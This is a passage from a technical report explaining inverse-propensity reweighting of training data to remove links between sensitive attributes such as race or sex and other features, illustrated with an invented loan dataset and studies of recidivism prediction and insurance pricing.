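# Reweighting training data by the inverse propensity of a sensitive attribute

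## Sensitive attributes, proxies and weighted training data

Reweighting by inverse propensity prepares data for training a predictive model by breaking the statistical link between a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, and the other features the model may use. It changes how much each record counts without editing the record itself. People whose features are more common in other groups than in their own count for more, and people whose features are typical of their own group count for less. With exact weights, the features have the same distribution in every group, so they no longer help predict which group a person belongs to.

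In this report, A is the sensitive attribute, the group membership whose traces reweighting is meant to remove. X is the set of features a model may use to make predictions, and Y is the label, the outcome it predicts. For example, a lender might want to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan (Y) from the applicant's credit history (X) without letting sex or race (A) influence the prediction. A can have more than two values, and it can combine several characteristics, such as race and sex, into one attribute with more groups.

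The running example is an invented set of 1,000 loan applicants in two groups. The only feature is whether an applicant has a long credit history.

| Group (A) | Long credit history (X) | Applicants | Repayment rate | Applicants who repay (Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes (X=1) | 450 | 0.90 | 405 |
| 0 | No (X=0) | 150 | 0.70 | 105 |
| 1 | Yes (X=1) | 100 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 1 | No (X=0) | 300 | 0.60 | 180 |

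In both groups, the repayment rate is 20 percentage points higher for applicants with a long history. At either level of history, the rate is 10 points lower in group 1 than in group 0. A long history is also less common in group 1 (25%) than in group 0 (75%).

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Even if the lender deletes the group column, X still helps predict an applicant's group. Of the 550 applicants with a long history, 100 (18%) are in group 1. Of the 450 without one, 300 (67%) are in group 1. Given only the group sizes, the best guess is always group 0, which is right for 60% of applicants. Given X as well, the best guess is group 0 for a long history and group 1 otherwise, which is right for 75%. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) applies the same test to a model's internal representation, which encodes group membership if one can decode the group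 from it better than chance.

Real datasets often have hundreds of features, which together can reveal a sensitive attribute even if each is only weakly correlated with it. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A single visit is poor evidence of someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many such hints. If two groups are the same size, and 55% of one and 45% of the other have some yes/no feature, guessing a person's group from that feature alone is right 55% of the time. With 101 such features, independent of one another within each group, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time, and with 401, about 98%.

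In a large feature space, the deleted column is usually redundant. If a model trained on the full data used A, a model trained without A can typically reconstruct it from the other features and compute nearly the same function. The textbook chapter also cites work that predicted a person's gender with very high accuracy from photographs of the retina, a feature few people would have thought to remove.

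A proxy is a permitted feature that predicts the label partly because it carries information about the sensitive attribute. In the loan table without the group column, 485 of the 550 applicants with a long history repay (88%), against 285 of the 450 without one (63%), a gap of about 25 points. Within each group, the gap is only 20 points. The other 5 points arise because the long-history applicants are mostly from group 0, which repays more often at any given history. A model trained on X alone will attribute all 25 points to credit history. In regression, statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias, and Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, use it to explain why race still influences models that leave it out.

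Leaving A out is called fairness through unawareness. It is appealing because anyone can check it by reading the list of features. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a Stanford course text, describes that check as the easiest to do and the hardest to defend, and gives ZIP codes as an example of a proxy. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also points to geographic location, and says that unawareness reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient.

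*Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, which uses occupation as its example of a proxy for gender, argues that deleting the proxies too is usually not workable, because nobody can foresee every combination of features from which a model could approximate the attribute. Deleting credit history from the loan data would also remove both the misleading 5 points and the 20 points that hold inside each group. Reweighting is attractive largely because it is meant to keep the feature while cutting its link to the group.

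### What demographic parity requires

Demographic parity is the condition that a model's predictions are statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. If the prediction Ŷ is a yes or a no, this means that the share of people who get a yes is the same in every group:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1).

If the prediction is a score, the whole distribution of scores has to match across groups, not just the average. A lender who approves all applicants with a long credit history, and no others, approves 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1. This rule fails the condition badly even though it doesn't use the group.

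Johndrow and Lum give a simple argument for where such differences come from. When a model receives only X, its prediction for a person depends on x and on nothing else about that person. The approval rate in group a is therefore an average over the feature values that occur in the group:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = Σₓ P(Ŷ=1 | X=x) · P(X=x | A=a).

The first factor on the right describes the model's behaviour and does not depend on a, so any difference between groups must come from the second factor, the distribution of features within the group. If that distribution is the same in every group, then X is independent of A, and every model built on X satisfies demographic parity. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a model that gives everybody the same answer satisfies parity even when the distributions differ.

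Johndrow and Lum then looked at how far real features are from this condition. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, gathered by the news organisation ProPublica, and trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict re-arrest within two years. Its inputs were age, sex, the number of adult prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges. Race was not an input, but all six features were associated with race far more strongly than chance could explain. The predictions therefore also differed by race, and many more African American defendants had predicted probabilities above about one half. Logistic regression, a simpler model, gave similar results.

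Their own remedy was to replace each recorded feature value with an adjusted one that roughly reflects how high the person ranks among people of the same race. The distributions of predictions then became nearly identical across races, with little loss of accuracy. The probability that the model ranks a random re-arrested person above a random person with no re-arrest, the usual measure here, fell from 0.72 to 0.71. Reweighting aims at the same independence of X and A but leaves the values unchanged, and it achieves that independence only within the training data, because new cases such as a lender's next applicant cannot be reweighted.

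Much of the disagreement over whether parity is the right goal is about how far to trust the label. Johndrow and Lum defend parity for re-arrest because police stop, search and arrest African Americans disproportionately, which makes re-arrest a biased measure of re-offending. Without good evidence on how actual re-offending differs by race, they would treat the races as equal in this respect. In the loan example, 85% of group 0 and 65% of group 1 repay. If those figures are accurate, predictions that satisfy parity must miss part of a real difference between the groups. *Classification* describes a case in which parity holds but the treatment is still bad. A company hires the same share of two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other, and the carelessly selected group then acquires a poor track record.

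Equal predictions also do not guarantee equal error rates. Among the Florida defendants who were not re-arrested, the original model wrongly flagged 24% of African Americans and 13% of Caucasians. After the adjustment, those figures were 18% and 22%, so the gap shrank and reversed.

### How a weight enters training

Training a model means searching for the version of it that makes the smallest errors on known cases. A loss function puts a number on each error. Squared loss, for instance, is the square of the difference between the prediction and the true label. Ordinary training minimises the sum of the losses over all records, which gives every record the same say. Weighted training multiplies each record's loss by that record's weight w before adding up:

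total loss = w₁·loss₁ + w₂·loss₂ + … + wₙ·lossₙ.

Weights adjust each data point's contribution to the training loss, as *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes. A record with weight 2 has the same effect as two identical records with weight 1, and a record with weight 0.5 counts half as much as it would with weight 1.

Weighting can change the best prediction without changing any label or feature. For example, three applicants have the same features, but two repaid (Y=1) and one did not (Y=0). Under squared loss, the best single prediction for all three is the average of their labels, 2/3. If the applicant who defaulted gets a weight of 2, the best prediction becomes the weighted average, (1 + 1 + 2·0) / (1 + 1 + 2), which is 1/2. Doubling all three weights would make no difference, because only their relative sizes matter.

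Resampling has the same effect as weighting the records during training. It draws a new dataset from the old one, with replacement, so that each record's chance of selection at every draw is proportional to its weight. In the case above, the applicant who defaulted has a 2/4 chance at each draw and the other two have 1/4 each. About half of a long series of draws will be defaults, so an unweighted average over them will be near 1/2. In general, the expected loss of a record drawn this way equals the weighted total loss divided by the sum of the weights, so minimising one minimises the other.

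A finite resample will, by chance, contain some records too often and miss others altogether, which adds noise that direct weighting avoids. However, resampling works with training software that has no setting for weights. The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed both methods, as *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) recounts, though they calculated their weights from the label and not from the features.

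Either way, the result is a dataset in which each record counts in proportion to its weight. The following sections call this the weighted data. Statisticians also call it a pseudo-population, because the weighted records behave like a sample from a hypothetical population.

### Where inverse-probability weights come from

Dividing by a probability comes from survey sampling. Suppose a statistical office interviews one in ten rural households and one in a hundred urban ones. A plain average of the answers would give rural households too much weight. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed in 1952 how to correct for this by giving each unit a weight inversely proportional to its probability of entering the sample. Each rural household then stands for 10 households and each urban one for 100. de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, remark that the insight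 looks surprisingly simple in hindsight. It was important because it showed that unequal sampling need not bias an estimate, provided that the probabilities are known and none of them is zero. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz had an analogous result in 1943 for samples that can include the same unit more than once. In the original setting, the probabilities were known because the survey's designers had chosen them.

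The second step came from studies of medical and other treatments that were not assigned at random. Patients who receive a treatment may be older or sicker than those who do not, so comparing them directly is misleading. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, defined the propensity score as the probability that a person receives the treatment given their observed characteristics, e(x) = P(Z=1 | X=x), where Z=1 means treatment. They proved that among people with the same score, the observed characteristics have the same distribution in the treated and the untreated, so one number per person is enough to balance all the characteristics used to define it. They noted that the score is almost always unknown outside randomised experiments, so researchers have to estimate it.

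Rosenbaum and Rubin used the propensity score to match people, sort them into classes and adjust regressions. Rosenbaum later added weighting by the inverse of the score, according to *The performance of different propensity-score methods for estimating differences in proportions* (Austin, 2010). This weighting follows Horvitz and Thompson's logic, but uses the probability of receiving the treatment instead of the probability of entering the sample. *A primer on using balancing weights to estimate inverse probability weights* (Thelen, Miano and Keele, 2025) describes weighting methods as perhaps the most popular kind of adjustment in epidemiology today.

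In fairness applications, group membership takes the place of the treatment. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016), for example, treats the protected group as the treatment group. The propensity P(A=a | X=x) is then the probability that a person with features x belongs to group a. The word "propensity" is a little odd for race or sex, which nobody assigns the way a doctor assigns a drug, but the conditional probability is well defined. In the loan table, an applicant with a long credit history has a propensity of 0.18 for group 1 and 0.82 for group 0. For an applicant without a long history, the propensities are 0.67 and 0.33. The weight of a record is its group's share of the whole population divided by the propensity for that group.

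## How the weights make features look the same in every group

As a formula, the weight of a record from group a with features x is

w(a,x) = P(a) / P(a|x),

where P(a) is short for P(A=a) and P(a|x) for P(A=a | X=x). This is a formula about guessing people's group from their features, so it isn't obvious that it should do anything to the features within a group. Bayes' rule, which turns a conditional probability around, supplies the link.

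### The derivation

Bayes' rule expresses the propensity in terms of how common the features are within the group:

P(a|x) = P(x|a) · P(a) / P(x).

Substituting this into the weight makes P(a) cancel:

w(a,x) = P(a) · P(x) / [P(x|a) · P(a)] = P(x) / P(x|a).

So the weight also equals how common the features x are in the whole population divided by how common they are in group a. People whose features are half as common in their own group as in the population get a weight of 2.

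Before weighting, a share P(x|a) of group a has features x. After weighting, the share is

P(x|a) · w(a,x) = P(x|a) · P(x) / P(x|a) = P(x).

After weighting, the distribution of features no longer depends on the group a, so it is the same in every group as in the whole population. Because x stands for a complete combination of features, the groups match in the correlations between features as well as in their averages. If 3% of all applicants are renters under 30 with two credit cards, then such applicants will also make up 3% of the weighted total of each group.

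To see what happens to the label, write the probability of a complete record as a product of three factors:

P(a,x,y) = P(a) · P(x|a) · P(y|x,a).

Multiplying by the weight replaces the middle factor and leaves the other two alone. With P_w for probabilities in the weighted data,

P_w(a,x,y) = P(a) · P(x) · P(y|x,a).

These probabilities add up to 1, so the average weight is 1 and the weighted data have the same total size as the original.

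The reweighting therefore preserves the group shares P(a), the overall distribution of features P(x), and the distribution of the label given features and group, P(y|x,a). It preserves P(y|x,a) because the weight depends only on a and x. Two applicants from the same group with the same history get the same weight even if one repaid and the other defaulted, so the repayment rate among such applicants does not change.

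What changes is the link between features and group, since P_w(a|x) is now simply P(a). The relation between the label and the features alone changes as a consequence:

- original data: P(y|x) = Σₐ P(a|x) · P(y|x,a)
- weighted data: P_w(y|x) = Σₐ P(a) · P(y|x,a)

Both lines average the group-specific rates. In the original data, the average at each x uses the mix of groups at that x, while in the weighted data it uses the same mix at every x. A model trained on the weighted data with only X as input learns the weighted-data average.

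*Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) gives the weight in a third form, P(a)·P(x) / P(a,x). The numerator is the joint probability a and x would have if they were independent, and the denominator is their actual joint probability. Randomly shuffling the group column would also make a and x independent, but it would not help the lender, because each person's features and label would stay paired and P(y|x) would not change. Weighting keeps each person's true group attached to their label and changes only how much that person counts.

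The independence doesn't require sex or race to be a cause of anything. Miguel Hernán and James Robins point out in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) that it holds in the weighted data even when the assumptions needed for a causal reading fail. The same proof works if an ordinary feature replaces the sensitive attribute. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) use such weights while training random forests and neural networks, to separate one feature at a time from the others before judging how much that feature matters.

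### The loan data after weighting

In the loan example, dividing the group shares (60% and 40%) by the propensities gives four weights.

| Group | Long credit history | Applicants | Propensity for own group | Weight | Weighted applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 450 | 0.818 | 0.733 | 330 |
| 0 | No | 150 | 0.333 | 1.8 | 270 |
| 1 | Yes | 100 | 0.182 | 2.2 | 220 |
| 1 | No | 300 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 180 |

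The second form of the weight gives the same numbers. 55% of all applicants and 25% of group 1 have a long history, so group 1 applicants with a long history get a weight of 0.55/0.25 = 2.2.

After weighting, group 0 still counts as 600 applicants and group 1 as 400, but 55% of each group now has a long history (330 and 220 applicants). Group 0 makes up 60% of the weighted applicants at either level of history, so knowing someone's history no longer helps in guessing their group. Before weighting, it raised the success rate from 60% to 75%.

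The weights leave the repayment rates in the four rows unchanged, but they change the rates by credit history alone, from 88% to 86% for people with a long history and from 63% to 66% for the rest. The gap between these two rates shrinks from about 25 points to 20, which is the gap within each group.

The label still depends on the group after weighting. Group 0 repays at 81% and group 1 at 71%, compared with 85% and 65% before. The remaining 10-point gap is the difference between applicants with the same history, which no weight that depends only on a and x can change.

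### What the numerator does

Many accounts of inverse-probability weighting leave out the numerator and use 1/P(a|x). These weights also give every group the same feature distribution. In the loan data, applicants with a long history get a weight of 5.5 in group 1 and 1.22 in group 0, and those without one get 1.5 and 3. Each group then counts as 1,000 applicants, 550 of whom have a long history. The share is again 55% in both groups, but the groups are now the same size and the weighted data are twice as large as the original. Hernán and Robins describe the result as two copies of the whole population, one for each group.

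At any x, the weighted share of group 1 is proportional to P(A=1|x) · 1/P(A=1|x), which is 1, and the same is true of group 0. After weighting, each group therefore has probability 1/2 at every x, whatever its real size. *Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (2026) includes this argument in a proof.

Any weight of the form g(a)/P(a|x) makes features and group independent, provided that g does not depend on x. Setting g(a) = P(a) keeps each group's original share of the data. Hernán and Robins call the weights P(a)/P(a|x) "stabilized" because they usually vary less than 1/P(a|x). In their data on 1,566 smokers, grouped by whether they quit, the unstabilized weights ranged from 1.05 to 16.7 and the stabilized ones from 0.33 to 4.30.

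If an analyst only compares the average outcomes of the two groups, g cancels out, because it multiplies every record in a group by the same number. For example, the estimated difference in weight gain between quitters and non-quitters was 3.4 kg with either set of weights. But g does not cancel when a single model learns from both groups. With real group shares, the repayment rate for a long history is 0.6 · 90% + 0.4 · 80% = 86%, and with equal groups it is 85%. The difference grows when one group is a small minority. If group 1 were 5% of applicants, the two rates would be 89.5% and 85%. Both sets of weights make X and A independent, so the choice depends on whether the model should describe the actual mix of people or a hypothetical even one.

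### Choosing a different target population

So far, every group has taken on the feature distribution of the whole population. That is one choice of target population, the distribution that all groups are made to match. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, put the alternatives into one family:

w(a,x) ∝ h(x) / P(a|x).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and h is any non-negative function of the features. The proof is the same as before. The weighted joint probability of a and x is proportional to P(x)·P(a|x)·h(x)/P(a|x) = P(x)·h(x). This does not depend on a, so every group has the same feature distribution, proportional to P(x)·h(x). If the real group shares matter, multiplying the weights by P(a) restores them.

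Every set of weights that makes features and group independent belongs to this family. Under such weights, the weighted joint distribution is a product q(a)·r(x). Dividing it by the original joint distribution, P(a|x)·P(x), gives the weights q(a)·[r(x)/P(x)] / P(a|x), which are in the family with h(x) = r(x)/P(x).

With two groups, e = P(A=1|x) is the propensity for group 1, and 1−e is the propensity for group 0. The table lists four choices of h and, for each one, the resulting share of applicants in the loan data who have a long history.

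| Target population | h(x) | Weight in group 1 | Weight in group 0 | Long history, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1/e | 1/(1−e) | 55% |
| People like group 1 | e | 1 | e/(1−e) | 25% |
| People like group 0 | 1−e | (1−e)/e | 1 | 75% |
| Region where both groups are common | e(1−e) | 1−e | e | 45% |

With h = 1, the target is the distribution of the two groups combined. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) uses this target when it describes reweighting as giving the protected and unprotected groups the distribution of the original total population. This target is the natural choice for training data because the lender will receive applications from both groups.

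With h = e, the target is group 1. Its members keep a weight of 1, and each member of group 0 gets a weight equal to their odds of belonging to group 1. In the loan data, those odds are 0.22 for applicants with a long history and 2 for the others, so group 0's 450 and 150 applicants count as 100 and 300, the same numbers as in group 1. Social scientists have long used these odds weights to estimate what one group's wages would be if its members had the other group's qualifications.

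*Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences* (Giesecke and Jann, 2024) applies the weights to German survey data from 2015. Public-sector employees had 14.1 years of education on average, and private-sector employees had 12.4. Applying odds weights, which ranged from 0.25 to 3.46, to the private-sector employees raised their average to 14.1. Their average full-time work experience fell from 14.3 years to 13.5, also matching the public sector. The matches were close but not exact because the propensities were estimates.

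With h = e(1−e), the weights emphasise people whose group is hard to predict from their features. h is largest at e = 1/2 and falls to zero as e approaches 0 or 1. Each person's weight is the probability, given their features, of belonging to the other group, so it cannot exceed 1, and estimates based on these "overlap weights" tend to vary less. In the loan data, the groups are more evenly mixed among applicants without a long history, so these applicants get more weight and the share with a long history drops from 55% to 45%. Li and Li (2022), in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, compare this target to an intersection of the two groups, whereas h = 1 corresponds to their union.

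Another choice, h = min(e, 1−e), imitates pairing similar applicants across the two groups. The 100 long-history applicants in group 1 and 450 in group 0 allow 100 pairs, and the remaining 300 applicants in group 1 and 150 in group 0 allow 150 pairs. In the paired dataset, 100 of the 250 applicants in each group would have long histories. That is 40%, the same share as in each group of the weighted data.

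The targets in the rows other than the everyone row are distributions, though they are easy to misread as lists of people. Choosing h = e keeps every member of group 0 but gives some more weight and others less. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods under violations of the positivity* (2025), which calls h the tilting function, explains that every version in the family still averages over everybody, with h determining how much each kind of person contributes.

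The choice of target population doesn't affect whether the features are balanced, but it can change the measured gap in outcomes between the groups if that gap varies with the features. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use* (2026) explains this for medical treatments. In the loan data the gap is 10 points at either level of credit history, so every target gives 10 points. If the gap were instead zero for people with a long history and 20 points for the rest, it would average 9 points over everyone, 15 over people like group 1, 5 over people like group 0 and 11 over the region of overlap. Each figure is correct for its own target population. Li and colleagues object to using the combined population by default, partly because the people in a dataset are often not a sample of any population that someone would want to describe.

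### Several groups, combined attributes and continuous attributes

The derivation works for any number of groups. Each person has one propensity per group, these add up to 1, and the weight uses the propensity for the person's own group. Li and Li (2018), in *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments*, extend the family of targets this way to compare medical spending among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. Weighting each person in group a by P(b|x)/P(a|x) matches every group's feature distribution to that of a chosen group b.

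For the region where all groups are common, they use

h(x) = 1 / Σₖ [1/P(k|x)],

which equals e(1−e) when there are two groups. A single small propensity is enough to make it small. With four equally likely groups it is 0.0625, but if one propensity falls to 0.01 and the other three share the remainder equally, it falls to about 0.009.

When the sensitive attribute combines race and sex, the denominator has to be the joint probability of both given the features, P(race, sex | x). Balancing race and sex separately is not enough. For example, suppose there are four groups of 250 people, and a feature occurs in 75% of White men and Black women but only 25% of White women and Black men. The feature then occurs in 50% of White people, Black people, men and women, so separate weights for race and sex would all equal 1 and change nothing. Among people with the feature, joint weights are 0.67 for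 White men and Black women and 2 for White women and Black men. The weights are reversed for people without it. This weighting brings the feature's rate to 50% in all four groups. The drawback is that more groups have to match the target, and each has fewer people.

A continuous attribute such as age needs one change. The probability of any exact age is zero, so densities replace probabilities:

w(a,x) = f(a) / f(a|x).

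*Independence weights for causal inference with continuous treatments* (2021) uses this ratio as the true weight that its method is meant to approximate. The numerator matters more here than with two groups because, without it, the weights would make every age equally common, and the total weight would be infinite for an attribute with no upper or lower limit.

Densities are also harder to estimate than probabilities. When Hernán and Robins studied changes in the number of cigarettes people smoked per day, they assumed a normal distribution around a regression prediction and got weights between 0.19 and 5.10, with the mean of 1.00 that the theory requires. They warn that results can be extremely sensitive to such assumptions. A common way to avoid estimating a density is to sort ages into bands, but the weights then balance the features only between bands, and differences by age within a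 band remain.

### Overlap

The derivation divides by P(x|a), so it needs that number to be above zero. The condition, which statisticians call overlap or positivity, is

P(A=a | X=x) > 0 for every group a and every x with P(X=x) > 0.

Every combination of features that occurs in the population must have some chance of occurring in every group.

Weights can make features look the same in every group only if each group includes people with every feature value found in the population. If nobody in group 1 has a long credit history, for example, the weighted share of long histories in group 1 is zero whatever the weights, while the share in the population is not. Weights also cannot supply the missing labels, as *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes in the case of medical treatments. The data contain no information on how often a long-history applicant from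 group 1 would repay.

When overlap fails, the formula still gives every record a finite weight, because every record that exists belongs to a group with a positive propensity. Without the 100 long-history applicants of group 1, for example, the weights in the loan data would be 0.67 for long histories and 2 for short ones in group 0, and 0.5 for the rest of group 1. Software would compute these weights without an error, even though the weighted share of long histories is 50% in group 0 and zero in group 1. The failure does affect the average weight. The 900 remaining applicants have a total weight of only 750, an average of 0.83. Hernán and Robins recommend checking that the average is close to 1 for this reason, among others.

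There are two ways to restore balance. The first is to set h(x) to zero wherever a group is missing, which removes people with those features from the target population. Overlap weights do this automatically, since e(1−e) is zero when e is 0 or 1. In the example, the lender would be left with applicants who have no long credit history. The second is to drop the feature that causes the violation from X. The condition applies only to the features that the weights are supposed to balance, so it holds once credit history is dropped, but the weights then don't balance credit history.

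Collecting more data does not fix some violations of overlap, because some feature values never occur in one of the groups. If A is sex and X includes a record of having given birth, no sample of men will contain the missing cases. Such features also reveal the attribute most clearly. Even when overlap holds, the weights can be very large. A propensity of 0.001 satisfies the condition, but in a group that makes up 40% of the population it produces a weight of 400.

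## What a model learns from the weighted data

A model that sees only X must give everyone with features x the same prediction, and training picks the one with the lowest weighted loss. In the weighted data, each group counts for its population share P(a) at every x. Under squared loss, the cost of predicting f for everyone with features x is therefore

Σₐ P(a) · E[(Y − f)² | x, a],

where E[… | x, a] is an average over the members of group a with those features. The prediction that minimises this cost is

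m(x) = Σₐ P(a) · E[Y | x, a].

This is the weighted-data average from the previous section, derived here from the training loss. In the loan data, the predictions are 0.86 for a long credit history and 0.66 otherwise, compared with 0.882 and 0.633 without weights. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, gives the same m(x).

This assumes a model flexible enough to fit a separate prediction for every x, and enough data to estimate each prediction well. A straight line fitted to a complicated relationship can't equal m(x) everywhere. But the weights leave P(x) unchanged, so the weighted squared loss equals Σₓ P(x)·(f(x) − m(x))² plus a constant. Minimizing it therefore gives the restricted model closest to m in average squared distance over the real mix of applicants.

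### Removing omitted-variable bias

In the loan data, a long history adds 0.20 to the repayment rate within each group, and belonging to group 1 subtracts 0.10 at either level of history. A model without A and without weights learns a gap between the two levels of history of

0.20 + (−0.10) · (0.18 − 0.67) ≈ 0.25.

The last bracket is group 1's share of the applicants with a long history minus its share of those without one. In the weighted data, group 1 makes up 40% of both sets of applicants, so the bracket is zero and only the 0.20 remains. The model still omits A, but the omission no longer distorts the effect of credit history.

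The bias can also go in the other direction, and weighting can then make a model rely more on a feature that is correlated with the group. Suppose 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0 had long histories, with the same repayment rates as before in each cell. Applicants with long histories would then come mostly from the group that repays less often. The unweighted gap would be only 15 points, and weighting would raise it to 20.

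### The discrimination-free predictor

In the insurance literature, m(x) is the discrimination-free price. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways to set a premium. The best-estimate price is E[Y|X,A], which uses the protected attribute directly. The unawareness price is E[Y|X], which leaves the attribute out but still uses P(a|x) implicitly. The discrimination-free price averages the best-estimate prices over A, using the same group shares for every x. These can be the shares among the insurer's own customers, which give m(x), or any other fixed set. Using other shares corresponds to changing the numerator of the weights.

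Their small example has 589 health insurance customers, 45% of them women. The numbers in brackets are claims per customer.

| Customers | Women | Men | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 claims from 133 (0.241) | 4 claims from 24 (0.167) | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 28 claims from 131 (0.214) | 48 claims from 301 (0.159) | 0.176 | 0.184 |

Women claim more often than men, and 85% of the smokers are women. Under the unawareness price, smokers therefore pay partly for being mostly female. With gender shares fixed at 45% and 55%, the price difference between smokers and non-smokers falls from about 0.053 to 0.016. Women cause 53.6% of claims in this example, but they would pay 47.8% of the total under the unawareness price and 45.7% under the discrimination-free price.

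The adjusted prices add up to 110.8 claims, but the customers made 112. Such a shortfall can arise when the difference between the groups varies with x. The loan data has no shortfall. The difference there is 10 points at either level of history, and the average prediction stays at the true repayment rate of 0.77. To correct a shortfall, Lindholm and colleagues suggest adding a flat amount to every premium, scaling all premiums up, or picking different fixed shares. In their example, a share of 48.3% women makes the total correct.

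The averaging can also make people pay for risks they don't have. A larger invented portfolio in the same paper includes birth-related costs, which only women aged 20 to 40 incur. Under the paper's parameters, these costs are about 0.11 per woman in that age range. If 45% of policyholders are women, the discrimination-free price adds about 0.05 to the premium of everyone aged 20 to 40, including men.

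The name does not settle whether the prices are fair. Lindholm and colleagues don't claim that their definitions match any country's law, and they don't recommend the adjustment in all circumstances. They also point out that if the labels "woman" and "man" were swapped in the example, men would gain instead, so the formula does not correct for historical injustice. They credit the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor with essentially the same procedure in 2011, for models that profile people statistically. Lindholm and colleagues add a justification from probability theory and the treatment of the shortfall.

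### Parity in the weighted data and parity in use

In the weighted data, X is independent of A, so every function of X satisfies demographic parity. In the loan example, 55% of each weighted group has a long history, so any rule based only on history has the same average prediction in both groups. That average is 0.77 for both the model trained with weights and the model trained without them. An auditor who tests for parity on weighted data will find it in any model that uses only X, so the test is useless for checking such a model.

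The weights apply only to the training data. Among real applicants, three quarters of group 0 and one quarter of group 1 still have long histories, so the model's average predictions differ between the groups.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual repayment rate | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.200 |
| Average prediction, trained without weights | 0.820 | 0.695 | 0.124 |
| Average prediction, trained with weights | 0.810 | 0.710 | 0.100 |

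Weighting removes only the part of the gap that came from using credit history as a proxy. The remaining 0.100 is the 20-point effect of a long history multiplied by the 50-point difference in how common long histories are. If the lender approves everyone with a prediction above 0.75, the two models approve the same people, 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1. In the reversed example, where long histories are more common in group 1, weighting widens the gap in average predictions from about 0.076 to 0.100.

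Lindholm and colleagues define indirect discrimination through independence under the probability distribution used for pricing. They describe that independence as an artifice that generally does not match the real portfolio. Reweighting training data is therefore unlikely to produce equal approval rates.

If Y is independent of A given X, the weights don't change what a model learns, apart from sampling noise. P(y|x,a) is then the same for every group, so its average over the groups doesn't depend on their shares. The weighted data therefore have the same joint distribution of X and Y as the original data, and the result holds for any kind of model, flexible or not. For example, if 90% of applicants with a long history and 70% of the others repaid in both groups, the predictions would be 0.90 and 0.70 with or without weights. Either way, the average predictions would be 0.85 in group 0 and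 0.75 in group 1.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, use this case to argue against demographic parity as a rule for insurers. In their invented portfolio, the expected claim equals one permitted feature, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute. A second feature, with a correlation of 0.9, affects only how variable the claims are. They regard a price equal to the first feature as plainly non-discriminatory, since the protected attribute adds nothing to the prediction of claims. But this price violates demographic parity. Under a parity rule, the insurer would have to charge everyone the same, while a competitor could keep using the first feature if it happened to be uncorrelated with the protected attribute among its own customers.

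This argument is strong when the label is a paid insurance claim, but much weaker for a biased label such as re-arrest. A feature such as prior offences can absorb the bias in policing, so the recorded label may look independent of race given X and still be biased.

### Transforming the features instead

Parity among real applicants requires a change that still applies when the model is in use. One option is to change the features themselves, as in Johndrow and Lum's method, which replaces a person's value with the one that has the same rank in the target population. If F(x|a) is the share of group a with a value of at most x, and F(x) is that share in the whole population, the new value is

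x̃ = F⁻¹(F(x|a)).

A person at the 80th percentile of their own group gets the value at the 80th percentile of the population, with ties broken at random. In the loan data, the method would relabel 120 of group 0's 450 applicants with long histories as not having one, and 120 of group 1's 300 applicants without long histories as having one. That gives 330 applicants with long histories in group 0 and 220 in group 1, the same numbers as in the weighted data.

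A model trained on the relabelled records would predict 0.816 for applicants with a long credit history and 0.713 for the others. If the lender relabels new applicants in the same way, the average prediction is 0.77 in both groups, so the gap between groups also disappears when the model is used. However, a long credit history raises the prediction by only 10 points, half of its real effect within each group.

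Johndrow and Lum adjust multiple features in sequence, because adjusting each one separately can leave combinations that still reveal the group. In a simulation with two features, separate adjustment reduced the difference between the groups' predictions but left one group with a much longer upper tail. Sequential adjustment nearly eliminated the difference. In the Florida data, they adjusted age first, then the number of prior offences given race and adjusted age, then the three juvenile counts, and finally sex. Because the adjustment uses random draws, they made 50 adjusted copies of the Florida data and averaged the predictions.

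The adjustment left accuracy at 67% for African American and 68% for Caucasian defendants, but it widened the gap between the groups in how often a prediction of re-arrest was correct, from 4 points to 12. Before the adjustment, 71% of the African American and 67% of the Caucasian defendants whom the model flagged were re-arrested. Afterwards, the figures were 75% and 63%.

The transformation also needs the sensitive attribute of every new person, because it ranks people within their own group. Two people with identical records but different groups can therefore get different predictions. In the loan example, an applicant with a long history would get an average prediction, over many random draws, of about 0.79 in group 0 and 0.82 in group 1. This conflicts with some laws. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) reads the European Union's gender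 rule as requiring that a man and a woman with the same rating factors pay the same premium. A model trained on weighted data meets this condition because it never receives A as an input.

### Fitting on X and A, then averaging

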